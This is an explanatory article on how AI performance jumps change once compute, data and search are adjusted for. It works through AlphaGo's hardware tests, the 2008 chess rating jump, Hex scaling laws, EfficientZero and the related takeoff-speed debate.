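# Compute-adjusted versus raw performance in judging AI breakthroughs

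## What does it mean to adjust AI performance for compute?

Adjusting AI performance for compute means comparing AI systems at equal amounts of computation, instead of comparing whichever system held the record at each date. Researchers do this because a program that suddenly beats its predecessors has often used far more computing power, so a chart of records by year combines gains from better methods with gains from more computing power. The adjustment matters most in debates over whether AI advances in leaps, because several of the most famous leaps coincided with a large increase in hardware.

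That argument developed around AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had long warned that machine intelligence might arrive very abruptly, responded on Facebook on 27 January. Based on DeepMind's paper, he judged the result to be at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He took it as evidence against the idea that progress always follows a smooth exponential and that new algorithms never bring sudden gains. He worried less about Go itself than about the hint that fairly simple neural networks could generalize somewhat like the human cortex. The economist Robin Hanson, who had argued for gradual progress in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, noted on his blog Overcoming Bias that Yudkowsky now considered his own side confirmed.

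Six weeks later, on the eve of AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sedol, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2016) argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that nobody could infer a large advance in method from AlphaGo's earlier victory without first adjusting for hardware, data and effort. He was responding to press coverage rather than to Yudkowsky, but his point applies to both. DeepMind had used more processors than any earlier Go project on record, a large collection of games from an online server, and a team of 15 to 20 people in a field where one or two was normal. Brundage still thought the achievement was impressive, but he doubted that it was as sudden as it looked.

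### The basic terms

Compute is the amount of calculation a system uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the calculation used to produce a model. Inference compute is the calculation the finished system does each time it plays a move or answers a question. DeepMind used training compute to produce AlphaGo's neural networks, and the program used inference compute during games to search through possible continuations. Giving it five minutes a move instead of two seconds would raise its inference compute about 150-fold without changing the networks.

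Elo ratings measure playing strength in Go and chess. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), whatever their absolute ratings, with a draw counting as half a win. A 200-point gap gives an expected score of 0.76, and a 400-point gap gives 0.91.

A scaling curve shows how one method's performance changes as its compute grows. Brundage drew a rough one for AlphaGo from DeepMind's tests, with the number of graphics processors on one axis and Elo on the other. A field's raw series shows the best performance reached at each date, regardless of the compute used. A compute-adjusted series either compares performance at equal compute or tracks how much compute is needed each year to reach a fixed level of performance.

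A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures such jumps in years. Suppose a quantity had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new device now reaches 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the device came 95 years early. The investigation calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. The size of a jump can depend heavily on which past trend the analyst extends. The steamship Great Eastern came about 400 years early if warship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early if they had been following a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than an exponential.

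Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming influence on the world, and the dispute is over how fast and how smooth it will be. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took up Hanson's side, expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. On a gradual path, people would have time to test weaker systems and win governments' support before the dangerous ones exist. Yudkowsky expects little such warning, and he cites AlphaGo as a small-scale example.

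### One set of programs, two charts

An invented example shows what the adjustment does. Five programs hold the record in some board game, one after another:

| Program | Year | Compute per move (FLOP) | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2003 | 10^10 | 1600 |
| B | 2007 | 10^11 | 1800 |
| C | 2011 | 10^12 | 2000 |
| D | 2015 | 10^13 | 2200 |
| E | 2016 | 10^16 | 2800 |

Plotted against time, the record rises by 50 points a year for twelve years and then by 600 points in one year. By AI Impacts' method, that is an 11-year discontinuity, because twelve years of progress happened in one. E would win about 97% of its games against D. Plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale, all five programs lie on one straight line, with no jump between D and E. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 200 points, and E used 1,000 times as much compute as D.

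If E had instead scored 3000, it would have been 200 points above the line. The line reaches 3000 only at 10^17 FLOP, ten times the compute E used. The compute efficiency gain is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one, so here it would be ten. Of the 800-point rise, the extra hardware would account for 600 points and the better method for 200.

The line runs through different programs from different years, as it does in nearly all the real data, so it is not the scaling curve of any one program. Suppose D's code reached only 2500 when rerun on E's hardware. Half of the 600-point leap would then be due to E's method, even though E sits exactly on the line. The line looked straight because programmers improved their methods as their machines grew more powerful.

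### Caused, predictable, unimportant

People who say that compute explains a jump in AI performance may mean that the extra compute caused the jump, that an observer could have predicted the jump, or that the jump gives no reason to think differently about AI progress. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false.

To judge how much of an improvement came from hardware, we need to know how well the old program would have played on the new machine, and the new program on the old one. Brundage could answer half of this question for AlphaGo, because DeepMind's own tests showed that hardware alone moved it from amateur to professional strength. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) plotted the records of chess and Go programs first against date and then against compute. Tenfold more compute was associated with 242 more Elo points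 in chess and 246 in Go. Differences in compute accounted for 88% of the variation in strength among the chess programs, but only 49% among the Go programs. The Go programs were typically about 400 points above or below the fitted line, so a program could beat an opponent of the strength predicted for its compute nine times in ten and still not be unusual.

Even the 88% is weaker evidence than it seems. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program, running on one ordinary 1994 processor, would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov several years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with far more compute. Chess methods must therefore have improved enormously. Yet the regression leaves just 12% of the variation to everything other than compute, because code and hardware improved together. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim not on the correlation but on experiments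 in which engineers in these fields give the same calculation more computing time. Those experiments support the view that compute helps, but they don't show how much of any particular jump came from compute.

Researchers can train old and new language modeling methods side by side, and the share of progress they attribute to compute depends on the level of performance at which they compare the methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer is a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its gain in compute efficiency grows with the amount of compute used.

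Brundage's second adjustment, for data, also matters. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using different combinations of model recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. An improvement that remains after adjusting for compute may therefore come from better data rather than a better algorithm.

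The same dispute over causes resumed in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base language model predicts unseen text. Writing for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the figures against release date in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objected that a mundane explanation should be considered first, namely that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and caught up on unused compute. If so, compute and better methods both contributed to the faster decline, and a plot of loss against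 release date cannot show how much each contributed.

Predicting a jump in performance takes more than knowing what would cause it. A forecaster in 2015 who knew the line in the invented example would still have missed E unless they had also guessed that somebody was about to use a thousand times more compute. In that example, compute grows as much in one year as it normally would in twelve, so after the adjustment the surprise is the size of the budget rather than the quality of the program. Actual forecasts for Go were better than talk of a lost decade suggests. Brundage reports that Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend of computer Go in 2011 and expected superhuman play in four years, an error of one year. Yamashita used dates alone, which suggests the raw series had some value, although progress slowed after 2011 and a forecast made later would probably have given a later date. Brundage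 extended AlphaGo's scaling curve to the thinking time of the coming match and found that hardware and time might be enough to reach roughly Lee Sedol's level, about 3500 Elo.

Predicting a score is also different from predicting what a system will be able to do. In the discussion that Astral Codex Ten recounts, Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, mostly continued the existing trend on a standard test of text prediction. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have used that trend to predict which new abilities would appear, or at what model size. The difference remains in 2026. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, when models learn to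 write code and solve science problems.

Yudkowsky most firmly rejects the claim that a jump does not matter, though he concedes many of the technical points. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he grants that AlphaGo contained very little innovation relative to earlier AI technology. It still broke the trend in Go. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability, so a small technical step can produce a large practical one. Showing that AlphaGo was mostly familiar technology on a large cluster does not answer this argument, because that is one of its premises. Yudkowsky compares the appeal to smooth curves to a shell game in which abilities jump, somebody points to an underlying quantity that did not, and the audience is told to expect abilities to change gradually. Christiano replies that he will gladly forecast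 gradual change in benchmarks, revenue or jobs, and that Yudkowsky should name the quantity he expects to jump.

Brundage does not make the claim either. He took AlphaGo as a sign that its methods scale, and thought that the same project ten or twenty years later might have jumped straight from amateur to superhuman play because of better hardware. But the adjusted figures clearly do matter for the later question of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI would improve AI software ever faster while hardware stayed roughly fixed. Gains that depend on ever larger machines would then be out of reach. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the worry with a made-up example in which a technique worth a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP might be worth a factor of 4 at 10^25. He guesses that the effect is small, given how AI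 companies probably measure their progress.

### What would show that jumps largely vanish

The claim that jumps in performance largely vanish after adjustment can be tested by comparing systems at equal compute. The best evidence would be that the old method closes most of the gap when run at the new system's scale. The next best would be a scaling curve, measured before the new system appeared, that passes close to the new result. Any remaining gap above the curve should be small compared with the ordinary scatter of programs around it, and should represent less than ten years of progress, the threshold at which AI Impacts begins counting discontinuities. The result should also hold whether one counts training or inference compute, because a system can use little compute at inference after using a great deal in training. "Largely" describes the well-known cases as a group, so one good fit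 cannot establish the claim.

A wide gap between the old and new methods at equal compute would be evidence against attributing the advance to hardware alone. So would an old method whose performance levels off, so that no realistic amount of hardware would let it match the new one. Gwern says that Go programs relying purely on Monte Carlo tree search, the dominant technique before AlphaGo, had stagnated and still did not come near human champions years later. If so, running them on more hardware would never have matched AlphaGo's strength, and a straight line through the record-holders would hide a real change of method.

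## How is the adjustment calculated, and which compute is counted?

Suppose an old method's score rises by a fixed number of points each time its compute doubles:

S = a + b log2(C)

S is the score, C is the compute, b is the number of points gained per doubling, and a is a constant that sets the starting level. An old system scored S0 with compute C0, and a new system scores S1 with compute C1. The extra compute alone would have given the old method b log2(C1/C0) more points. The unexplained part of the jump, U, is whatever is left:

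U = (S1 − S0) − b log2(C1/C0)

The old method would need another U/b doublings of compute to close that gap, so the compute efficiency gain is 2^(U/b).

Some evidence supports using the logarithm of compute. Thompson and colleagues found that steady improvement in weather prediction, protein folding, oil exploration, chess and Go required exponentially growing computing power.

Suppose a new program is 600 Elo stronger than the old one and uses 32 times the compute, which is five doublings. If the old method gains 100 Elo per doubling, the extra compute accounts for 500 points. The other 100 are equivalent to one more doubling, a 2-fold efficiency gain. If the old method gains only 60 Elo per doubling, the extra compute accounts for 300 points, and the other 300 are equivalent to five more doublings, a 32-fold efficiency gain.

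| Old method's Elo per doubling (b) | Explained by 32 times the compute | Unexplained | Compute efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 600 | 0 | none |
| 100 | 500 | 100 | 2-fold |
| 60 | 300 | 300 | 32-fold |
| 40 | 200 | 400 | 1,024-fold |

In a 2026 newsletter essay, the research group Epoch AI defines effective compute as actual compute multiplied by this efficiency gain. In the example, effective compute grows 64-fold at b = 100 and 1,024-fold at b = 60, although the hardware is the same in both cases. The split in Elo points changes fairly gradually with b, but the efficiency gain changes exponentially, so the reliability of a published gain depends on how accurately the slope b was estimated.

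### Why the slope must come from the old method

The calculation estimates how well the old program would have done with the new program's compute, so the slope b has to be measured on the old program. A slope fitted to historical records also reflects improvements in code, so it is usually too steep.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) describes an experiment from the 1970s in which Ken Thompson pitted versions of the chess machine Belle, differing only in speed, against each other. Each extra level of search added about 200 Elo until the machine reached a rating of around 2000, and less after that. Searching one level deeper takes roughly six times the speed, so 200 Elo per level is about 77 Elo per doubling of speed. Levy and Newborn later tried to confirm the figure from the historical record. They found that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs had also gained 200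 points for each level that faster hardware added. Grace objects that hardware could account for that whole gain only if chess software had barely improved in those eleven years.

Even the right program may not gain the same Elo from every doubling of compute. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) repeatedly halved the compute of the chess program Stockfish 8 and played each version against the next. The first halving, from 17.5 million positions per move, lowered its rating by 14 Elo, the fourth by 35 and the twelfth by 335. The measurements are noisy, especially at high compute, where Hippke played fewer games, but the gain per doubling clearly shrinks as compute grows. The rate also differs between programs. The gain for another engine, Houdini 3, fell below 70 Elo per doubling only above 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8's did so at around 1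 million.

This flattening can make the calculation unreliable. Stockfish 8 lost an average of 117 Elo with each of the twelve halvings of compute. Suppose a successor beats it by 600 Elo with 32 times the compute. At the average slope, compute explains 583 of those points, so the successor seems to owe almost all of its gain to compute. At the slope measured near the top, compute explains only 70 points, and the formula gives an efficiency gain of about 250 billion. When b is close to zero, it is better not to quote the efficiency gain, and instead to report the unexplained points and say that the old method could not have reached the new level with any realistic amount of compute.

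If nobody ever ran the old method at large scale, the analyst has to extrapolate from smaller runs, and the result may be wrong. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs using LSTM experiments that stop below 10^17 FLOP, but their efficiency estimates reach 10^23. In its essay, Epoch AI calls this kind of extrapolation heroic. An old method may also be unable to make full use of extra hardware. Grace reproduces tests of the Go program Pachi in which clusters without fast shared memory gained less from extra simulated games than a single machine did. A program written for one processor might gain nothing from a hundred until somebody rewrites it, and whether the rewritten program is still the old method is a matter of judgment.

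The result also depends on which system's compute is adjusted. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed two matches between an old chess engine and a new one. In the first, the new engine gets less compute until it barely beats the old engine on the old machine. In the second, the old engine gets more compute until it equals the new engine on the new machine. In Christiano's made-up example, the first match gives a 100-fold efficiency gain and the second a 10,000-fold gain, because programmers design new engines for big computers. The formula above corresponds to the second match.

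For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran a version of the second match using Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times the compute to play as well as the new one. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster over the same period, and eight times the compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 Elo, or 63 per doubling.

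Hippke concluded that compute explains 30 to 50% of recent progress in chess, but that is probably too high. The percentages come from dividing the 189 Elo gained from faster hardware by the gap between the two versions of Stockfish, which is 379 Elo on an independent rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests. Both gaps were measured on equivalent hardware, so they leave out that gain. With it included, the full improvement should be nearer 568 or 820 Elo, which makes compute's share about 23 to 33%. All the games were very fast, at 30 seconds or less, and longer games might give a different split.

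### The 2008 jump in chess ratings

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated chess programs for almost forty years by playing them against each other on standard machines. At the end of 2007 its top program, Rybka 2.3.1, had a rating of 2935. A year later the top program was Deep Rybka 3, with a rating of 3238. The top rating had risen by 303 points in a year, compared with a little over 50 points a year before that. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* measures this as a four-year discontinuity, the most notable break in an otherwise regular series, but well below the organisation's ten-year threshold.

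That year the association also switched its test machine from a 1.2 GHz single-core processor to a 2.4 GHz quad-core one and moved to a 64-bit operating system. From the association's chart alone, one can't rule out that the new machine accounts for the entire change in performance.

The testers also ran the new program, Deep Rybka 3, on the old computer, where it scored 3066, according to association notes reprinted by the chess news site ChessBase. That is 131 points above the previous year's leader on the same hardware, which leaves the other 172 points of the gain attributable to the new machine.

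The split changes if the old program moves to the new machine first. Grace reports that the average program gained 120 points from the new hardware. If Rybka 2.3.1 was typical, it would have reached about 3055, and better software would account for the other 183 points. Two other rating lists, CCRL and CEGT, support the view that software contributed substantially. Neither changed its hardware, yet top ratings on both rose sharply when Rybka 3 appeared, though by roughly 120 points less than on the Swedish list. Grace's charts of these two lists contradict Hippke's suggestion, made in reply to a reader, that the jump was peculiar to the Swedish list.

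So the new machine accounts for between 40 and 57% of the jump. The rest is still more than two years of normal progress in a single year, but it puts Deep Rybka 3 only one or two years ahead of the trend instead of four.

The efficiency gain is much less certain than the split in points. The new machine has twice the clock speed and four times the cores, so it is nominally eight times as powerful, or three doublings. The average program gained 120 points from the upgrade, which works out to 40 Elo per doubling and an efficiency gain of about 24-fold. Deep Rybka 3 gained 172 points from the same upgrade, or 57 per doubling, and using that slope by mistake would give an efficiency gain of only 5-fold. The factor of eight is also crude, because doubling the number of cores and doubling their speed do not help a chess program equally.

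### Training compute and search compute in Hex

Chess raters are mostly concerned with the machine a program plays on. For systems that learn, the compute spent on training before the game also matters. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how training compute trades off against compute used during play in the game of Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped grid, and each tries to connect their own two sides. Hex suits this measurement because a bigger board makes the game harder without changing the rules.

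Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a network learns by playing against itself with the help of a tree search. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024, and some trained for much longer than others. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against each other, 1,024 games per pair, to calculate their Elo ratings. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards this small, so Jones set its rating at zero and gave weaker players negative ratings.

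For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating reached at each amount of training compute. The curve is flat at first, while the networks play no better than chance. It then rises in a straight line, and it goes flat again at perfect play. On the sloping part, with n for the width of the board, the fitted equation is:

Elo = 510 log10(C) − 430n − 4400

Playing strength rises by about 150 Elo per doubling of compute. According to Jones, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the games. Each extra row on the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Curves fitted on small boards predicted the results on larger ones quite accurately.

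The flat sections can mislead an analyst when a method has been tested only at small scale. On the 9×9 board, the fitted curve starts to rise at around 4×10^12 FLOP and reaches perfect play at around 10^16. An analyst who had seen only runs below 10^12 FLOP would have measured a slope of zero and then credited the later improvement to a breakthrough in method, although Jones used the same algorithm throughout.

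The size of the network matters too. Each network eventually stopped improving, and the overall curve kept rising only because Jones also trained larger ones. So a fair test of an old method must let its developers resize it for the new budget.

Performance rose smoothly with compute, without the jumps that might have marked a sudden insight. Jones warns that this could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling in the games Connect Four and Pentago.

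All these results used the same amount of search, 64 positions per move. Jones then took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and let them search from 1 to 512 positions. A program with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. This trade-off held until the search shrank to a single position.

Suppose two Hex programs are equally strong, but the second used ten times as much compute for training and one-fifteenth as much for search. Adjusting only for inference compute would make the second program look 15 times more efficient, while adjusting only for training compute would make it look ten times less efficient. Both conclusions are wrong because the programs use the same method and only divide their compute differently between training and search. The same caution applies to DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware,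 which varied only the search.

One remedy is to subtract both contributions, each with its own slope:

U = (S1 − S0) − b_train log2(training ratio) − b_search log2(search ratio)

Jones's results imply a gain of about 150 Elo per doubling of training compute and about 130 per doubling of search compute. The two have to be counted separately, because training uses so much more compute that a 15-fold change in search would barely affect a combined total. A network good enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board needs about 500,000 FLOP to evaluate a position, so a 64-position search takes around 3×10^7 FLOP per move. Training takes as much compute as hundreds of millions of such moves. Jones was surprised at first that so little search compute could replace so much training compute. Jones's eventual explanation was that search only has to solve the position on the board, while training has to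 prepare the network for every position that might arise.

### What each measure leaves out

Published figures for training compute usually cover only the run that produced the finished model. They leave out compute the model uses afterwards for search or reasoning, and can also leave out compute that went into other models. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned by imitating a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute, but this apparent thirtyfold efficiency gain does not count the compute needed to train BERT first. For recent language models, companies also publish too little about the compute they use after pretraining for anyone to work out a reliable trend.

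Inference compute has the opposite weakness, since it ignores what developers prepared in advance. Stockfish has used a neural network to judge positions since version 12, so some of Stockfish 13's 32-fold advantage comes from training, which a count of positions per move leaves out. Chess programs can also look up endgames that other computers have already solved and stored in tables. The largest of these tables take up 140 terabytes, and Hippke estimates that they add about 50 Elo. Hippke's tests excluded them, and Christiano had also asked to exclude them in the experiment he proposed.

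Measuring in dollars shows who can afford a system, but it mixes gains from better chips with gains from better programs. Hippke's two desktop processors each cost less than $1,000. At a fixed price, a buyer in 2021 got eight times the calculation and a program that was 32 times more efficient, for a combined 256-fold improvement. An analyst working in dollars would see all of this as a gain at no extra cost and could not tell how much came from programmers. A FLOP count doesn't show whether a larger total came from cheaper chips or more spending, which is why Christiano did not want to compare an old program on a very expensive machine with a new one on a cheap machine.

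Counting all the compute used in research, including failed runs and preliminary tests, comes closest to measuring what an advance required. This total can be far larger than the compute used in the final run. Jones could train a perfect 9×9 Hex player in under three hours on one graphics card, but the whole set of training runs took about 500 hours. Jones needed most of those runs to draw the curves, so a team that only wanted a strong player would have needed fewer. Outsiders rarely know the total for a commercial system. Even with full records, the total is hard to divide fairly between projects, because one failed experiment may save several later projects from the same mistake. Counting all research compute also makes the first team to succeed look inefficient next to anyone who copies the result.

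Researchers who train programs by trial and error often count samples, the amount of experience a program needs to learn, instead of compute. A sample count does not include how much calculation the program does on each sample, and a developer can often reduce the number of samples needed by using more compute on each one.

### EfficientZero and the choice between samples and compute

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from about two hours of experience per game. On a set of 26 games, it averaged 194% of a human player's score. The best earlier program on this test, SPR, averaged 70%. EfficientZero was a modified version of DeepMind's MuZero, which averaged 56% under the same conditions.

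Yudkowsky thought that this result, if it held up, plainly contradicted Christiano's expectation of gradual progress. In the published transcript of the discussion that followed, the researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the new score was a little under three times the old record and said this did not seem outlandish. Yudkowsky replied that the ratio of two scores means very little. He wanted to know how many times more samples, or how much more computation, the previous best method would have needed to match the new score. This is the same idea as the compute efficiency gain, and its advantage is that rescaling the scores doesn't change the answer. Christiano agreed that the number of game frames was the natural unit.

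The size of the gain in frames depends heavily on the older program chosen for comparison. Ye and colleagues claimed that EfficientZero needed 500 times fewer frames than DQN, an earlier DeepMind program that took 200 million frames to reach a similar level. But the usual version of DQN was not designed to use few frames. Gwern compared EfficientZero with the version of MuZero that learns repeatedly from stored games, and guessed that MuZero would need only about four times as many frames to catch up. The guess assumed that MuZero's score would keep rising in proportion to its frames. If its progress slowed, as it usually does in training, the true figure would be higher. Christiano also suspected that it was more than four.

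He was still not very surprised. By his rough estimate, sample efficiency on this test had improved about fourfold and then twofold in the previous two years, so another fourfold step was within the normal range. Few people had worked on the problem, and he thought most researchers in the area would have expected the combination of SPR's way of predicting the game and MuZero's search to work well, using fewer samples but more compute.

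One of the changes in EfficientZero runs a fresh search on old experience to correct outdated estimates, which doubles the compute used to reprocess stored games. Nobody in the exchange estimated how much compute SPR or MuZero would have needed to match EfficientZero's scores, so its compute efficiency gain is unknown. The gain could even be less than one, which would mean that EfficientZero needs more compute than they do to reach the same scores, even though it needs far fewer frames.

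EfficientZero's ideas did improve its results. When Ye and colleagues removed the component that trains the program to predict the next state of the game, its average score fell from 194% to 88% with the same number of frames. Whether it is better to save frames or compute depends on the task. A robot has to gather experience in real time. Ye and colleagues had such uses in mind when they noted that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to match the 21 million games AlphaZero played in training. An Atari simulator can produce new frames easily, so for Atari itself compute is usually the scarcer resource.

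## Was AlphaGo a jump once its hardware is counted?

DeepMind published ratings for AlphaGo on eight different sets of hardware, so outsiders can try to adjust for hardware themselves. They have still reached different answers, disagreeing partly about the hardware and partly about how fast computer Go was improving before DeepMind entered the field.

### Computer Go before 2015

Go players measure differences in strength in handicap stones, the extra pieces a weaker player puts on the board before the game to even it out. Amateurs hold kyu ranks or, above those, dan ranks, and one rank is worth about one stone. Professionals have their own dan ranks, from one to nine, which are much closer together in strength.

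Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and Christiano later used the same figure, citing Grace's report. But progress was uneven. In the Ing Cup, whose winning program then played strong young humans, the smallest handicap at which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change during another three-year period.

Faster machines contributed to this progress, but only once programmers had a method that could use them. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processing power did little to improve Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. That changed with Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program plays out many random games from the current position and concentrates on the moves that win most often. A faster machine can play more of these games.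 Grace reproduces a 2008 study of two such programs, MoGo and FatMan, in which each doubling of compute added around 100 Elo, with smaller gains at higher levels. At that rate, hardware would account for roughly half of all progress in Go.

Then the best programs seemed to stall. In 2012 the program Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a professional of the highest rank, with a four-stone handicap. Its main rival, Crazy Stone, beat Yoshio Ishida with the same handicap in 2013. *Human vs. Computer Go* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reports that Zen was the strongest program until AlphaGo appeared in October 2015, and that Zen could still beat a top professional with four stones but lost with three.

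AlphaGo arrived roughly on time by the thirty-year trend, but anyone who took those three flat years as the new trend saw three or four years of progress arrive at once. The site computer-go.info puts results on a single scale by treating a top professional as a 9-dan amateur and counting a four-stone handicap as 3.5 stones. On that scale, Zen was at about 5.5 dan in 2012, and programs improving by one stone a year would have caught up with the best professionals around the end of 2015. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Yamashita's 2011 forecast came so close because AlphaGo's arrival roughly fit the thirty-year trend.

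Forecasters were just as divided. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that programs were gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. A reader of Christiano's later debate with Yudkowsky cited this as evidence that AlphaGo broke the trend. But at Bostrom's rate, a gap of three or four stones should have closed in three or four years, unless the last stones were much harder to gain than the earlier ones. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, also predicted another ten years. The games researcher Michael Bowling, when Brundage asked him in early 2015, predicted five years at most.

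### DeepMind's hardware test

AlphaGo combined the existing tree search with two neural networks. A policy network proposed moves a strong player might consider, and a value network estimated who was winning, so the search could skip most moves and rely less on random games. DeepMind described the program in *Nature* in January 2016. On a single machine, it had won 494 of 495 games against Crazy Stone, Zen and other programs. Fan Hui lost the formal match to a version spread across many machines, but won two of five informal games at a faster pace.

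In the hardware test, DeepMind gave AlphaGo two seconds a move and varied the number of ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks much faster than CPUs. The ratings for Crazy Stone and Zen are approximate and come from a separate tournament in the same paper. Their CPU counts come from Brundage, who found no established Go program using more than about 36 CPUs.

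| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen | up to about 36 | none | about 1,900 |
| Crazy Stone | up to about 36 | none | about 1,900 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, cluster | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| AlphaGo, cluster | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| AlphaGo, cluster | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
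| AlphaGo, cluster | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Programs at an event in November 2014 had run on two-core laptops, according to computer-go.info. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol with roughly 7,500 times the computing power Deep Blue had used against Kasparov, with about 75 times as many processors, each about 100 times better.

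The MoGo and FatMan study suggests that Crazy Stone would gain about 100 Elo from each doubling of hardware speed. The ratio between the two programs' hardware is harder to estimate, because Crazy Stone could not use a graphics card. A generous assumption for the hardware explanation is that even the smallest AlphaGo machine was eight times as powerful as Crazy Stone's. Those three doublings would be worth 300 Elo, which is more than AlphaGo's lead of about 280, so hardware would account for the whole lead without any contribution from DeepMind's methods.

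Adding one more graphics card changes the conclusion from no advance in method to a very large one. AlphaGo's lead grows to about 840 Elo, while its hardware at most doubles again, to 16 times Crazy Stone's. That much hardware accounts for 400 points, and the remaining 440 correspond to a 21-fold efficiency gain.

| AlphaGo version | Lead over Crazy Stone | Hardware ratio | Explained | Unexplained | Efficiency gain |
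|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 280 | 8 (assumed) | 280 | 0 | none |
| 2 GPUs | 840 | 16 | 400 | 440 | 21-fold |
| 280 GPUs, scaled by GPUs | 1,270 | 2,240 | 1,110 | 160 | 3-fold |
| 280 GPUs, counting only CPUs | 1,270 | 53 | 570 | 700 | over 100-fold |

The largest version of AlphaGo is no easier to judge. Hardware explains nearly all of its lead if computing power rises in proportion to the number of graphics cards, but less than half if we count only the kind of processor that Crazy Stone could use.

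Two of these rows are biased toward the hardware explanation. The one-GPU version was probably limited by its GPU, since 40 search threads had to share it. A second GPU added 557 Elo, the next two added 112, and the next four only 40. A comparison at one GPU therefore measures AlphaGo on poorly suited hardware. The row that scales by GPU count for the 280-GPU version assumes that Crazy Stone would have kept gaining 100 Elo per doubling through eleven doublings, although the gains in the 2008 study were already shrinking. AlphaGo itself gained only about 54 Elo per doubling between 8 and 280 GPUs.

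### How far ahead of the trend?

Brundage pointed out that DeepMind's headline comparison ran AlphaGo on eight GPUs, and that with one GPU it would have looked only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. The one-GPU version might not have beaten Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen that reportedly used neural networks and had briefly reached 7 dan on the KGS Go server that January. He thought AlphaGo probably improved on earlier programs at equal hardware, but by much less than the published gap.

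Facebook's program darkfmcts3, one of Brundage's own examples, is evidence against his argument. It also combined a neural network with tree search, and its largest version used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as the best single-machine AlphaGo. Facebook's program had reached a solid amateur 5 dan, while AlphaGo with eight GPUs was rated 2,890, almost level with the professional Fan Hui at 2,908. The comparison isn't clean, because Facebook's program had fewer CPUs and only one or two people worked on it, but a shortage of GPUs can't be why it was weaker.

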